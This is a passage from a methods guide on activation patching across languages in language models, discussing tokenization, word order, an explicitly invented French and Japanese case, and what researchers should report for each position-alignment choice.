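If none of the 640 patches had any real effect, about 32 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the best positions using half of the facts and report the success rate on the other half. Each patch should also cover the same number of layers, because patching several layers at once can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, patching several layers at once typically raised the peak effect by at least 20%.

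### Results by subword count and word order

Finally, the researcher groups the results by the number of subwords in the source and target words and compares languages within each group. If French and Japanese differ only for names of three or more tokens, tokenization is the likely cause. Word order has to be tested separately, for instance with Turkish and Korean, which, like Japanese, put the country before "capital". Published patching studies report results by language, but none appears to have separated tokenization from word order, so this check is also a proposal.

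Studies that don't use patching suggest that the factors matter. *ALEE* (2026) compares how well sentence vectors capture meaning in different languages. Languages whose text is split into more subwords scored lower, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.79 on three datasets. These languages often have less training data too, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of splitting.

Von Rad and colleagues varied the tokenizer. They trained 39 models of a billion parameters each, either on one language (English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese) or on English paired with one of the others. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, shared among 419, 20, five or two languages. When fewer languages share the entries, each language gets more of them and its words are split into fewer tokens. They measured the share of sentences whose vectors were closer to their own translation than to any other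 sentence. For English and German, this share first reached 90% at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layer 10 with the two-language one.

The better tokenizers also made the models use more of the same neurons for a fact in both languages. For English and Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, disabling neurons identified in the other language did 10% as much fact-specific damage as disabling the language's own neurons. With the two-language tokenizer, it did 33% as much. The result for Chinese hardly changed. However, the benefit of training on two languages together stayed almost the same, and it was lower for Arabic and Chinese than for French and German with every tokenizer. Each configuration had only one training run.

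The grouped results are harder to interpret because splitting a word into subwords can make a patch miss the right vector, but can also make the model share less between languages in its early layers. If success falls as the subword count rises while the ceiling stays high, the model may really be sharing less, but because of the tokenizer rather than the language's grammar.

Equal token counts are not a complete control either. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, token boundaries matched meaningful word parts four times less well in Arabic than in English, even though the tokenizer divided its vocabulary fairly between languages. Training a separate tokenizer for each language doesn't equalize the counts. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 comparable tokenizers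 for 97 languages, and the same content still took very different numbers of tokens. Researchers who train their own models can control this more directly by forcing every test word to be a single token, as *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) does for Dutch and English.

### An invented case: French at 80%, Japanese at 45%

Suppose a researcher patches activations from English country names into French and Japanese prompts about capitals. The source country's capital becomes more probable than the target's in 80% of the French cases and 45% of the Japanese ones. All the numbers here are invented. The gap could arise because the model handles Japanese partly through separate mechanisms, even though the token positions are matched correctly. It could also arise because the code always overwrites the first token of the Japanese prompt, which is correct only for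 the two fifths of names that are a single token.

| Check | French | Japanese, mechanism partly separate | Japanese, wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from English | 80% | 45% | 45% |
| Within-language ceiling | 90% | 90% | 52% |
| Same, with a longer opening phrase | 89% | 88% | 10% |
| Unrelated country | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| One token to the right of the mapped position | 12% | 11% | 39% |
| Best position in the sweep | 80% | 47% | 78% |
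| Names of one token | 83% | 48% | 78% |
| Longer names | 78% | 43% | 23% |

With the wrong map, the ceiling is already low. The English patch covers 83% of the distance from the result for the unrelated country to that ceiling, close to the 88% for French. The opening phrase moves the country away from the first token, which makes the patch useless. The sweep then shows that the right position is the last subword of the country's name.

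With the right position map, patches between Japanese prompts work well, no other position helps much, and the subword count makes little difference. The English patch covers only 44% of the distance. The researcher should reword the English source as "France's capital is" before concluding that the mechanism is partly separate. If the English patch then covered 75% of the distance, word order would explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 45%, separate processing would be the better explanation, but only a partial one, because 45% is still far above the 9% for an unrelated country.

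### What to report for each choice

| Alignment choice | False verdict it favours | Sign that reveals it | What a paper should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token number | Less shared | A longer paraphrase in the same language breaks the patch | Token counts of both prompts and the copying rule |
| Last token of the prompt | More shared in late layers, less in early ones | An unrelated source with the same answer works as well | Results for every layer, with the unrelated source beside them |
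| Last subword of a key word | Less shared where words have many pieces or split-off endings | The ceiling also falls for these words | Subwords per word, starting layer, ceiling for each count |
| Word aligner | More shared if it links only similar words, less if missed links leave a sentence half patched | Words linked by hand give a different success rate | The aligner's error rate and the share of words it links in each language |
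| Mean of a word's subwords | Less shared for long words | The last subword alone works better within one language | Ceilings for both rules |
| One vector in every subword | More shared for heavily split words | The effect grows with the number of copies within one language | The result with a single copy |
| Only single-token words | More shared | Success falls when longer words return | How many words the filter removes, and how common they are |
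| Matching by role | Less shared when languages order the roles differently | The gap shrinks when both prompts use the same order | The list of roles, whether scores are sums or averages, results for both orders |
| Ignoring position | More shared when a component acts at different words | Its effects peak at different words in each language | Effects by position for the main components |
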